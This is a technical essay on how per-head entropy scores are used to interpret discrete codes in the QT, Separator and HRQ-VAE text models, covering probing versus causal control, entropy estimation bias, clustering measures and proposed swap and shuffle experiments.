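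SemAE's aspect summaries had an average ROUGE-1 of 31.24, compared with QT's 28.95. Judges also rated them more informative about the aspect, at −13.0 against −35.0 on a scale from −100 to +100. Human summaries scored +48.0. Part of SemAE's gain comes from how it selects sentences. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues dropped the requirement that sentences differ from the reviews as a whole, ROUGE-1 fell to 27.85, below QT. The comparison therefore doesn't show that choosing one head lowered QT's scores.

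They also looked at the sentences closest to particular clusters in each head, and found service in one head, food in another and small rooms in a third. These are selected examples from a different model, so they do not show what QT's other seven heads contained, but they do show that aspect information can be spread over several heads of a very similar encoder. QT's rule could not have detected this, because it always returns the head with the lowest mean, even if another head is almost as good.

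Hercules, a later summariser in Hosking's thesis, also uses aspect keywords without choosing a head. Its codes form paths through a hierarchy, and it estimates how likely each aspect is for each path. To summarise the service, it gives more weight to paths that are likely to be about service. Like QT, it uses a table of aspects by code, but it doesn't need to average over a head.

### From reviews to questions

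Lapata worked on both QT and Separator. In the talk *Summarization and Paraphrasing in Quantized Transformer Spaces*, Lapata (2021) gave interpretability as one attraction of discrete codes. The measure moved from one system to the other with three main changes.

Separator gives each head its own codebook, so every code in that codebook belongs to the head, even if the head never uses it. This may be why Hosking and Lapata divide by the size of the codebook. In QT, the developers had to work out which codes belonged to each head by checking which codes it assigned to sentences, so a code assigned to no sentence belongs to no head and is left out of the mean.

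Separator also uses labels instead of keyword counts, so its shares are shares of questions, whereas QT's are shares of keywords. In QT, a single sentence like "Great location and beautiful rooms" can count towards two aspects. Labels bring the measure closer to conditional entropy, which requires each item to have exactly one value. They also work better for wh-words than for aspects, because a program can usually read the wh-word directly from the question, whereas five keywords are only a rough guide to whether a sentence is about food.

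The purpose changed as well. Angelidis and colleagues used entropy to select a head for a task in QT, so they only needed to know which of eight scores was lowest. Hosking and Lapata used it to interpret their model, reading a low score as a sign that a head specialises in a property and is therefore independent of the others. QT's results offer little support for this interpretation, because Angelidis and colleagues scored the heads on aspect alone and the chosen head may also have carried sentiment or sentence length. A poor choice of head would have made QT's summaries worse, but a wrong interpretation of the scores would not affect Separator's paraphrases, because Separator does not use the scores to generate them.

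## Which heads encode question type and phrase structure, and do they control it?

Hosking and Lapata found that head 2 of Separator's four quantizer heads was the most predictive of the wh-word and of its position, at the start or the end of the question. Head 3 was the most predictive of prepositional phrases, such as "in the world". No single head determined length. Hosking and Lapata wrote that head 2 "has learned to control the high level output structure" and that head 3 controls the type of prepositional phrase. But the entropies only show that these heads' codes predict properties of the question that Separator encodes. Testing whether the codes also determine the properties of the question it generates requires changing the codes.

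### The scores for each head

Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the 16 entropies as numbers. The thesis shows them as colours on a heat map, so readers can compare the heads but can only estimate the gaps between them. It is also unclear which questions Hosking and Lapata counted. The paper has a general note that all reported scores are on the test split, and Hosking writes that the analysis focuses on question paraphrases, so the questions could come from Paralex, Quora or both. The two datasets have different mixes of wh-words and therefore different base-rate entropies. Without the base rate, we can't tell how much uncertainty head 2 removes.

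Training already pushes the four codes to carry the wh-word jointly, so the scores add only that one head predicts it better than the others. That head's number is arbitrary because all four heads start with the same role. Another training run might put the wh-word in head 4 or divide it between two heads. Hosking and Lapata attribute no property to heads 1 and 4, which may encode something other than the four listed properties.

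They infer from the length scores that length results from other properties of the form. However, the scores would look the same if several heads encoded length jointly, so that no single code revealed it, or if the codes held little information about length. The second possibility is realistic because questions with the same template can differ in length. For example, one may contain a longer name, which the decoder would have to get from the meaning vector.

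### One phrase type, not a parse

Head 3's result concerns much less than phrase structure in the linguistic sense. A parse shows how the phrases of a sentence nest inside each other. In "What is the widest suspension bridge in the world?", for example, "in the world" belongs to the same larger noun phrase as "the widest suspension bridge". None of the four properties captures nesting, the order of phrases or the number of noun phrases. Hosking and Lapata caution that the syntactic encoding will not necessarily match any specific syntactic formalism.

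The thesis defines the one phrase property as whether the question contains a prepositional phrase, but both the thesis and the paper conclude that head 3 controls *which type* of prepositional phrase the model uses. A yes-or-no label can't distinguish "in the world" from "for a living". If Hosking and Lapata used such a label, they showed only that head 3 predicts whether there is a prepositional phrase. If they labelled the type, the definition in the thesis is incomplete.

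### Predicting the input and controlling the output

Suppose head 2 assigns code 40 almost only to "how" questions. We can then guess from code 40 that the encoded question was a "how" question. Predictive entropy measures how good that guess is, but not whether replacing another code with code 40 would make Separator generate a "how" question.

For the four codes as a group, there is good evidence of control. Hosking and Lapata took one question from each paraphrase cluster as the input and another as the target. They then found a training question with the target's template and gave the decoder that question's codes instead of predicted ones. They scored the output with iBLEU, which rewards overlap with reference paraphrases and penalises copying the input:

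$$\text{iBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU}(\text{output}, \text{references}) - (1-\alpha)\,\text{BLEU}(\text{output}, \text{input})$$

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. With $\alpha = 0.7$, using the borrowed codes raised iBLEU from 14.84 to 29.99 on Paralex and from 5.84 to 12.34 on Quora. Only the source of the codes differed between the two conditions, so the codes affect the output.

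This test replaces all four codes at once, and neither the paper nor the thesis reports changing one Separator head's code while holding the other three fixed. The published paraphrases don't isolate a head either. When Separator turned "What is the income for a soccer player?" into "How much is a soccer players' salary?", the wh-word changed, the prepositional phrase disappeared and the question became a word shorter. The model predicted all four codes, so any of them could have contributed to these changes.

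Head 2 could predict the wh-word without controlling it. The other three heads might jointly carry the same information, and the decoder might rely on them instead. The meaning vector also limits the choice of wh-word, since few questions about a place can begin with "who". Sometimes the encoding has little effect on the output. For the input "What do Hondurans do for a living?", Separator generated "What do Hondurans eat?", which Hosking and Lapata list as a case of the decoder ignoring the encoding and producing a generic, high-probability sequence.

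A head could also control the wh-word without predicting it. For example, the decoder might produce "how" when heads 1 and 4 have codes from matching groups and "what" otherwise. Neither code alone would predict the wh-word, but changing either one could switch it.

The training scheme still makes it plausible that head 2 controls question type. If head 2 encodes the wh-word much more clearly than the other heads do, the decoder can reduce its error by using head 2. The bottleneck also leaves little room for unused information, because four choices among 256 codes can carry at most 32 bits.

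### Encoded information that a network does not use

Researchers have found the same problem in other networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, gives two reasons why accurately probing for a property does not show that the property affects the output. The probe may detect something correlated with the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, or later layers may never use the property.

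The standard demonstration is amnesic probing, which removes a property from a representation and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, whose training task is to predict hidden words from their context. They first trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's vector for each word. If $W$ is the classifier's weight matrix, they projected each vector $x$ with a matrix $P$ such that

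$$W P x = 0$$

This removes the directions the classifier relied on. They then trained a new classifier on the projected vectors, removed its directions, and repeated this until a classifier did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

Removing anything from a vector can do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. The table gives the results in per cent:

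| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe identified phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common label. Yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy of the six properties, but removing them reduced word prediction the most, by 87 points. Probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with importance for word prediction, although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

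The 87-point fall overstates how much BERT relies on grammatical relations. To erase them, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. Fine-grained part of speech is a clearer case, because removing it cut word-prediction accuracy to 12.3%, while removing random directions cut it only to 56.5%.

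The result for phrase boundaries also has limits. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both losses were slightly larger than those from removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also suggested that BERT might process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case the final vectors would still contain the information after BERT had used it.

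Separator's codes as a group do affect the output, so the narrower question is whether the head that best predicts the wh-word is the one through which the codes determine it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a similar case in language models. It starts with a direction that was found by a probe and influences behaviour, then investigates whether the individual features most closely aligned with that direction are responsible.

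### Changing single codes in HRQ-VAE

The nearest direct evidence comes from Separator's successor, HRQ-VAE, introduced in *Hierarchical Sketch Induction for Paraphrase Generation* (Hosking, Tang and Lapata, 2022). Like Separator, it combines a continuous meaning vector with discrete codes for form and learns from the same kind of exemplars. It replaces Separator's four separate heads of 256 codes each with three levels of 16 codes each, which gives 4,096 combinations.

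The levels work in sequence. Level 1 selects the codebook vector nearest to the syntactic encoding $z$. Level 2 selects the vector nearest to the remainder, which is $z$ minus the first vector, and level 3 does the same with what is still left. In general, the nearest code at level $d$ is

$$q_d = \operatorname*{argmin}_k \Big\lVert \Big(z - \sum_{d'<d} C_{d'}(q_{d'})\Big) - C_d(k) \Big\rVert$$

HRQ-VAE gives its decoder the sum of the three chosen vectors, whereas Separator joins its four vectors end to end. Two training choices encourage the levels to run from coarse to fine. The codebook vectors at each level start at half the scale of those at the level above, so lower codes make smaller adjustments. During training, HRQ-VAE also cuts off the hierarchy at each level with probability 0.3, so the decoder learns to work even when it receives only the upper levels.

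Hosking and colleagues print 14 outputs for the input "Two types of fats in body?", each with a different combination of codes. They conclude that level 1 mainly specifies the wh-word, and that lower levels encode details such as the article. Some of these outputs differ in only one code, so they can serve as a small swap experiment. The table shows seven of the ten such pairs:

| Level changed | Codes | First output | Second output |
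|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 3, 7) → (13, 3, 7) | How many types of fats are there in a body? | What are two types of fats in a body? |
| 1 | (0, 3, 6) → (5, 3, 6) | What types of fats are in a body? | What are the different types of fats in a body? |
| 1 | (5, 5, 7) → (13, 5, 7) | What are the different types of fats in body? | What are the different types of fats in body? |
| 2 | (5, 5, 7) → (5, 8, 7) | What are the different types of fats in body? | Types of fats are different from body fat? |
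| 2 | (13, 3, 7) → (13, 5, 7) | What are two types of fats in a body? | What are the different types of fats in body? |
| 3 | (13, 0, 2) → (13, 0, 6) | What are the different types of fats in the body? | What are the different types of fats in a body? |
| 3 | (13, 5, 14) → (13, 5, 8) | What are the different types of fats in the body? | What are the different types of fats? |

The first pair shows control clearly, because the new top code changes "how many" to "what" while the meaning and the two lower codes stay the same. But the other two changes at level 1 leave the wh-word unchanged, and one of them has no effect. A change at level 2 removes the wh-word. None of the five level-3 pairs changes the wh-word, although in two of them switching to code 8 drops "in body" or "in the body".

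A code's effect also depends on the codes above it. With level-3 code 7, the output has "a body" when the level-2 code is 3, but just "body" when it is 5. This makes sense in a hierarchy, where a lower code adjusts a vector that the upper codes have already set. A code may therefore have no fixed effect that a table of counts could show.

In a second example, Hosking and colleagues added the codes of the exemplar "How many states are in the USA?" one level at a time. With no codes, the model generated "What are the different types of fats in the body?" The first code changed this to "How many types of fats are there in the body?", and the second changed it to "How many fats does the body have?" With all three codes, the model generated "How many fat are in the body?", which is close to the exemplar's form but less grammatical.

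These examples do not fully match the counts for the same model. Hosking and colleagues also plotted how often each auxiliary verb occurred with each level-1 code, and each wh-word with each level-2 code. They concluded that level 1 strongly predicts the verb and level 2 predicts the question type. In the second example, however, adding the level-1 code changed the wh-word, and adding the level-2 code changed the verb from "are" to "does". The plots don't strictly contradict this, because level 1 may also predict the wh-word, and they did not plot wh-words for that level. But someone with only the plots would probably have tried to change the wh-word through level 2.

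Hosking and colleagues also tested the levels on the whole Paralex test set by giving the decoder codes from suitable exemplars and leaving out the lower levels. The full iBLEU score was 34.85 (with $\alpha$ at 0.8, so it is not comparable with Separator's earlier scores). Dropping level 3 lowered it by 2.5 points, and dropping levels 2 and 3 lowered it by 5.5. Like amnesic probing, this test removes information and measures the damage, and it shows that the decoder uses the lower levels. It was also a fair test for this model, which had been trained with missing levels. However, the drop in iBLEU does not show whether the output lost its article, its prepositional phrase or something else.

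The evidence on individual properties is therefore a few worked examples with nearly identical inputs. These examples come from a model whose design makes the top code influential, because that code's vectors start out largest. Separator's heads aren't ordered this way, so the results show that a single code can control the wh-word, but not that head 2's code does so in Separator.

### A swap experiment for Separator

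The missing experiment would not require training a new model, because Hosking has released trained versions of Separator for Paralex and Quora. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) provides a precedent for changing encoded information instead of deleting it. It contrasts its method with earlier ones that either could only remove information or were harder to control because they used gradients. Discrete codes are simple to change, since one can replace a code with another from the same codebook.

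*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a good intervention as one that alters a single factor, leaves the rest as intact as possible and tests a prediction about the direction of the change. For the wh-word, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Encode a test question and record its meaning vector and four codes. Use the mean of the meaning distribution instead of a random draw, so that chance does not alter the output. Generate a question from the unchanged codes as a baseline.
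2. Replace only head 2's code. If the baseline is a "what" question, choose a code that occurs mostly with "how" questions in the count table, and predict that the new output will begin with "how".
3. Do the same for heads 1, 3 and 4, one at a time, with replacement codes about as far from the originals as in step 2. This serves the same purpose as removing random directions in amnesic probing.
4. Label the wh-word, its position, the prepositional phrase and the length of every output. Check also that the output is fluent and still has the input's meaning.

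Not every form fits every question, so a random replacement code could produce a broken question, which would reveal little about what the head controls. It would be safer to take the new code from a real question that has the same codes in the other three heads. If there are too few such questions, one could use codes to which Separator's code predictor assigns a high probability.

The inputs should also have meanings that allow both wh-words. The moose cluster is suitable because it contains "What is the weight of an average moose?" and "How heavy is a moose?". These two questions differ in their prepositional phrase too, which head 3 is supposed to control. If head 2 controls only the wh-word, changing its code should give something like "How much is the weight of an average moose?", which keeps the "of" phrase. If the output is "How heavy is a moose?", either head 2 affects more than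 the wh-word or the decoder has changed the rest of the question to fit the new wh-word.

If Hosking and Lapata are right about head 2, swapping its code should usually produce the predicted wh-word, while swaps in the other heads should rarely change the wh-word. If swaps in several heads change it about equally often, those heads share control of it, even though head 2 predicts it best. If changing head 2 has little effect, the next test would keep its code and replace the other three with codes from a question with a different wh-word. If the output then has the new wh-word, the decoder gets it from those three heads.

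The same procedure would work for the other properties. For the prepositional phrase, one would compare the effect of swapping head 3's code with that of swapping each other head's code. For length, no head stands out in the entropies, so one would have to swap the codes of each head, and then of pairs of heads, to see which swaps make the output longer or shorter.

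## When does the entropy figure itself mislead?

A head can have a low entropy on a property while carrying almost no information about it. This can happen when one value dominates the property, when the head rarely or never uses some of its codes, or when the counts are small. These problems could affect Hosking and Lapata's case for head 2, which starts from low entropies. The count table shows all three, so they are easy to check for.

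### Properties with one dominant value

Suppose 95 of every 100 questions put the question word first. The base-rate entropy of fronting is then 0.286 bits, and a head whose codes are unrelated to fronting scores about 0.286. Another head might halve the uncertainty about a property with a base-rate entropy of 2 bits, and score 1 bit. The uninformative head looks better on raw entropy because its score is less than a third of the informative head's.

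The heat map in Hosking's thesis uses one colour scale for all four properties, so a pale (low-entropy) cell for fronting may only mean that few people ask questions like "a moose eats what?".

The base rate could undermine Hosking and Lapata's conclusion that no single head determines length, depending on how they reached it. Length can take many more values than fronting, so the base rate matters if they relied on all four scores being high compared with those for other properties. It is irrelevant if their reason was that no head stood out from the other three.

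For the wh-word, we can set rough limits on the base rate from Hosking and Lapata's bar chart of question types, although it gives no figures. The thesis version has seven categories ("what", "how", "when", "where", "why", "who" and "other") and a scale with 40 per cent as its highest mark, so no category seems to make up half of either dataset. The base-rate entropy is then at least 1 bit, and it can't exceed $\log_2 7$, or 2.81 bits. A score of 1 bit could therefore mean that a head removes none of the uncertainty about the wh-word, or almost two thirds of it.

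Quora's larger share of "why" questions also affects the base rate. The earlier mix of 60% "what", 30% "how" and 10% "who" questions has a base-rate entropy of 1.295 bits, but a mix of 50% "what", 25% "how", 10% "who" and 15% "why" would have 1.743 bits. A head could therefore score worse on one dataset than on the other just because the questions are more varied.

The remedy is to print the base-rate entropy next to the scores, or to divide the scores by it, as Rosenberg and Hirschberg do. But the ratio can exaggerate small effects. A head that removes 0.143 of the 0.286 bits for fronting gets the same ratio, 0.5, as one that removes 1 of the 2 bits for the wh-word. Reporting both the ratio and the number of bits removed is safer.

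### Rare codes

The plain mean in Hosking and Lapata's formula counts every code equally, however few questions it has. For example, a head C might give one code to 97 of the same 100 questions and use each of its three other codes for a single question: a "what", a "how" and a "who".

The large code has 59 "what", 29 "how" and 9 "who" questions, and its entropy is 1.275 bits. The other three codes have zero entropy because each contains only one question. The plain mean is $(1.275 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.319$ bits, which looks better than head A's 0.397. But the weighted mean is $0.97 \times 1.275 = 1.237$ bits, only 0.058 below the base rate. Someone who knew head C's code would guess the question word correctly 62 times in 100, compared with 60 without any code and 88 with head A's.

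A code with only one question has zero entropy for every property, even one assigned at random. If 100 of Separator's 256 codes had one question each, the plain mean of an otherwise uninformative head would fall by about 39 per cent. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how often each head uses each code, so readers can't tell how much this affects the published scores. QT has the same weakness, because the selection rule in *Extractive Opinion Summarization in Quantized Transformer Spaces* also takes a plain mean, and a code whose sentences contain only one keyword has zero entropy.

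Weighting each code by its number of questions solves the problem. Reporting how evenly a head uses its codes also helps. One measure of this is the effective number of codes, $2^{H(Q_h)}$, where $H(Q_h)$ is the entropy of the codes. It is the number of equally common codes that would have the same entropy. Head C has four codes but an effective number of only 1.2, while Head A has three codes and an effective number of 2.4.

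### Unused codes

Entropy is undefined for codes that a head never uses. If the program that computes the plain mean records them as zero and still divides by the full codebook size, the score falls in proportion to the share of unused codes. For example, head B's three codes carry no information about the question word, and each has an entropy of 1.295 bits. In a codebook of 256 entries, with the other 253 counted as zeros, its score would be $3 \times 1.295 / 256 = 0.015$ bits, which is almost perfect even though the head is as uninformative as possible.

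Unused codes do not affect the weighted mean either, because they have zero weight. A plain mean has to divide by the number of codes in use, as in QT.

Unused codes can't fully explain Separator's results. They would lower a head's scores on all four properties by the same factor. If the heads carried no information and differed only in how many codes they used, the same head would have the lowest entropy for every property. But head 2 has the lowest entropy for the wh-word and fronting, and head 3 for prepositional phrases. Some of the difference between these heads must come from what their codes group together, or from chance. The size of the difference is unknown.

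### Too few questions per code

Even a weighted mean is too low when the counts are small. Suppose a code has no connection to the question word, so its questions come at random from the 60/30/10 mix. The true entropy is 1.295 bits. If the code has only two questions, they have the same question word with probability $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$, and the measured entropy is zero. Otherwise it is 1 bit. The average is 0.54 bits, less than half the true value. With three questions, the average is 0.77 bits.

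The cause is that random variation makes a small sample look more uneven than its source. *Entropy Inference and the James-Stein Estimator* gives the technical version: the observed shares are correct on average, but the entropy calculated from them is not. This simple calculation is called the plug-in estimate. The Miller-Madow correction adds back an approximation of what is missing:

$$\hat{H}_{\text{MM}} = \hat{H}_{\text{plug-in}} + \frac{m - 1}{2n}$$

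Here $n$ is the number of questions with the code and $m$ is the number of different values among them. The correction is in nats, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits.

In a weighted mean, each code's correction is multiplied by $n_k/N$, and the code's size $n_k$ cancels. The total correction is

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \cdot \frac{m_k - 1}{2 n_k} = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_k (m_k - 1)$$

For Separator on the Paralex test set, which has 182,818 questions, the weighted mean is too low by an estimated 0.006 bits if a head uses all 256 codes and every code includes all seven question types. This error is negligible. Under the same conditions, the error is about 0.09 bits on the Quora test set, which has only 12,225 questions, or about 48 per code. For a property with 15 values, as length might have, it would be 0.21 bits. The error is also larger for heads that use more codes, which makes them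 look more informative than heads that use few.

The correction is unreliable when codes have very few questions. For the code with two questions, it raises the average from 0.54 to only 0.73 bits. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, studied this problem for recordings of nerve cells and warned that "bias-corrected" estimates can still be biased. This includes estimates from the jackknife, another common correction that recalculates the entropy with each observation left out in turn. Paninski also showed that standard confidence intervals greatly understate the error.

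More data helps if the number of categories stays fixed, because the error then shrinks roughly as $1/N$. Separator's codebooks have a fixed size, so the simplest remedy is to count more questions. The Paralex training set would supply about 5,700 questions per code, although heads might behave slightly differently on questions the model was trained on.

### Homogeneity, V-measure and normalised mutual information

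Standard clustering measures avoid several of these problems. One of them, homogeneity, is the share of the base-rate entropy that the code removes. It uses the weighted mean and adjusts for the base rate. But on its own, it gives a head a higher score for splitting its questions into smaller groups, and it would reach its maximum of 1 if every question had its own code.

Rosenberg and Hirschberg therefore pair it with completeness, which is high when questions with the same label share a code. It is the mutual information divided by the entropy of the codes instead of the entropy of the labels. V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two:

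$$V = \frac{2hc}{h + c} = \frac{2\,I(F; Q_h)}{H(F) + H(Q_h)}, \qquad h = \frac{I(F; Q_h)}{H(F)}, \quad c = \frac{I(F; Q_h)}{H(Q_h)}$$

The three example heads score as follows:

| Measure | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean entropy (bits) | 0.397 | 1.295 | 0.319 |
| Weighted mean entropy (bits) | 0.498 | 1.295 | 1.237 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.797 | 0 | 0.058 |
| Homogeneity | 0.62 | 0 | 0.05 |
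| Completeness | 0.62 | 0 | 0.24 |
| V-measure | 0.62 | 0 | 0.08 |

Only the plain mean ranks head C first.

The right-hand form of V-measure is also called symmetric normalised mutual information. *Voice Conversion Based Speaker Normalization for Acoustic Unit Discovery* (2021) uses it to judge how well automatically discovered speech units match known speech sounds. An older version divides by only one of the two entropies and does not penalise using too many units.

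V-measure may penalise Separator's heads too harshly for spreading a value across several codes. A head that uses 256 codes equally often has a code entropy of 8 bits. If the wh-word has a base-rate entropy of 2 bits, then even if this head determines it perfectly, its completeness is 0.25 and its V-measure is 0.4. The other 6 bits might describe something useful, such as the auxiliary verb. Homogeneity better measures how well a head predicts a property, while completeness indicates whether each value has its own code, so the two are more useful separately than combined in V-measure. V-measure also doesn't remove small-sample bias, and it still tends to favour many small clusters when there are few items in each.

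Research on speech usually reports the two directions separately. *HuBERT* pairs phone-normalised mutual information, which is homogeneity under another name, with two purities. Phone purity is the average probability of the most likely speech sound given the cluster, and cluster purity is the average probability of the most likely cluster given the speech sound. *Self-supervised Fine-tuning for Improved Content Representations by Speaker-invariant Clustering* (2023) and *Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification* (2024) report all three on the same recordings:

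| Source of the clusters | Clusters | Normalised information | Phone purity | Cluster purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, layer 7 (2023) | 256 | 0.630 | 0.639 | 0.154 |
| Base model, layer 11 (2024) | 500 | 0.669 | 0.685 | 0.093 |
| Fine-tuned model, layer 12 (2024) | 500 | 0.846 | 0.858 | 0.131 |

All three measures rise between the two models with 500 clusters, so fine-tuning on speech sounds did improve the match. Between the first two rows, normalised information rises slightly while cluster purity falls, which a single score would have hidden. This is expected when the same sounds are divided among more clusters, although the layers also differ.

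Normalising corrects for the base rate but not for a shortage of data. Suppose a system turns speech into codes from a codebook of 2,048 entries, and the test recordings contain only about 2,200 codes. If the system uses most of its entries, many of them occur just once. Each of those entries seems to determine the speech sound perfectly, so the normalised information comes out too high.

### Shuffled labels

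A permutation test shows how low a head's entropy would be by chance. It keeps each question's code but shuffles the question words among the questions. This breaks any link between code and question word without changing the base rate, the number of questions per code, the unused codes or the total number of questions. Repeating the shuffle, say, 1,000 times gives the range of scores a head with the same pattern of code use would get if its codes carried no information about the question word.

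Head C is small enough that its shuffled baseline can be calculated exactly. Its three single-question codes have zero entropy however the labels are shuffled, so the plain mean always falls between 0.307 and 0.328 bits. It averages 0.324 across shuffles, and about one shuffle in six gives a score as low as the real 0.319, so head C is no better than chance. Shuffling head A's labels gives about 1.2 bits on average, far above its real score of 0.397. Comparison with a shuffled baseline therefore reveals head C's problem even when the scores use the faulty plain mean.

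With a weighted mean, the average mutual information after shuffling also estimates the small-sample bias, which one can subtract from the real value. Some head always has the lowest score, so the test for a "best" head should compare the real lowest score with the lowest of the four scores in each shuffle.

A more demanding version shuffles labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that separate a language model's successful internal states from its failed ones. Success rates vary with a state's position, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat this control in all 50 main comparisons. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1,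 the margin averaged about 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 with LLaMA 3.1 8B.

For Separator, one could shuffle wh-words only among questions of the same length. If head 2 still predicted the original wh-words better than the shuffled ones, length alone could not explain its success.

### Repeated runs and error bars

Neither the paper nor the thesis gives error bars, repeated training runs or a shuffled baseline for the head analysis. Hosking and Lapata tested the statistical significance of their human ratings, so they held the paraphrases to a stricter standard than the heads. Similarly, the QT experiments average over five runs to measure how much training data QT needs, but plot the heads' entropies for one model.

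The choice of test questions is one of two sources of chance that error bars have to cover. Resampling the test set many times and recalculating the scores shows how much they vary, but each resample should draw whole paraphrase clusters rather than individual questions. The Paralex test questions belong to only 27,778 clusters, and questions within a cluster share a topic and often much of their wording, so treating them as independent would make the error bars too narrow.

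The other source of variation is training, because another run could divide the properties among the heads differently. Resampling from one trained model cannot show this. Training Separator took about two days on Paralex and one on Quora with a single graphics card, so five runs on each would take about 15 days on one card. Head numbers are arbitrary, so averaging "head 2" over runs would be meaningless, but one can record how far the best head for each property is ahead of the second best in each run. A clear leader for the wh-word in all five runs would mean that specialisation is a regular result of the training method, while a clear leader in only one would mean that it was luck.

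An untrained model is a useful comparison too. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that English sentences contain about 31.2 bits of information about their syntax trees. Their probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT but much less from an untrained model of the same design. Without that comparison, the result might have been due to the sentences themselves rather than BERT's training. Separator's heads need the same check, because even random weights can give similar questions similar codes.

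### Control tasks and memorisation

Readers who know the probing literature may ask whether a count table needs a control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to test whether a probe reads a property from a representation or learns the task by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word a random tag and used it for every occurrence, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

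They tested probes on word vectors from ELMo, an early language model. The table gives the results in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large network does almost as well on the meaningless one. Its score of 97.3 per cent on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors represent parts of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses this method, assigning random tags to the words of an African-language dataset.

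Most of this worry doesn't apply to a count table. It has no hidden layer and its only input is the code, so it can't infer the question word from other details of the question. It can memorise only when a code has just one or two questions, whose labels it then "predicts" perfectly. This is the small-sample problem again, and shuffling the labels measures it.

A low entropy could still mislead. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which is often enough to predict its tag. A quantizer head could predict the wh-word in a similarly indirect way, by giving each common template its own code. Since the template includes the wh-word, the code would predict it, and the head would have a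 low entropy without grouping "how" questions together.

A control task would assign each template a random question word, drawn at the real frequencies, and label all the template's questions with that word. For example, "How ADVP is a NP?" might be labelled "who", and "How many NP does NP have?" might be labelled "what". A head that groups questions by their question word would do much better on the real labels than on these random ones, while a head that identifies templates would do well on both.

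Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are unrealistic because they give a word like "love" a single random tag, although it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The objection has less force here, since all questions with the same template do have the same question word. Another difficulty is that, in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so the control measured the representation as well as the probe. For a count table this is an advantage, because the control is meant to test the codes.

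### How to report the measure

A sound report of per-head predictive entropy needs only a few additions to what Hosking and Lapata published:

1. Name the set of questions, its size, the possible values of each property and the base of the logarithm.
2. For each head, give the number of codes in use and the effective number.
3. For each property, give the base-rate entropy. For each head, give the weighted mean entropy, the mutual information in bits and the homogeneity.
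4. Shuffle the labels at least 1,000 times, report the average and range of the shuffled scores, and subtract the average mutual information from the real value.
5. Resample whole paraphrase clusters to get error bars.
6. Train at least five models from different random starts, and report the gap between the best and second-best head for each property in each model. Score an untrained model as well.
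7. Publish the count tables. Four heads and four properties make 16 small tables, from which anyone can calculate the other measures.

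## Does low entropy show that the heads are disentangled?

Low entropy does not show that the heads are disentangled. In 2021, Hosking and Lapata wrote that low entropy indicates "specialisation and therefore independence". Hosking repeats the sentence in the 2024 thesis but leaves out the claim of independence, a key part of the argument. Hosking and colleagues had already written in the 2022 paper on HRQ-VAE that Separator's codes "are not independent". They reported no measurement of the dependence, so its size is unknown.

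Two heads are independent if knowing one head's code doesn't change the probabilities of the other's codes. Disentanglement instead concerns how the properties are divided among the heads. A head can specialise in a property even if the heads are neither independent nor disentangled.

### Why independence mattered

When Separator paraphrases a question, a small network chooses the most probable code for each head separately. This is sure to give the most probable combination only if the codes are independent given the input $X$:

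$$P(q_1, q_2, q_3, q_4 \mid X) = \prod_{h=1}^{4} P(q_h \mid X)$$

Suppose ten paraphrases suit an input. On two hypothetical heads, D and E, four have the codes (3, 8), three have (5, 1) and three have (5, 2). The most common code is 5 on head D, shared by six paraphrases, and 8 on head E, shared by four. Predicting each code separately therefore gives (5, 8), which none of the ten paraphrases has. The decoder may never have received this combination in training, because all four codes there come from one exemplar. This is probably what Hosking and colleagues mean by a "mismatch between training and inference".

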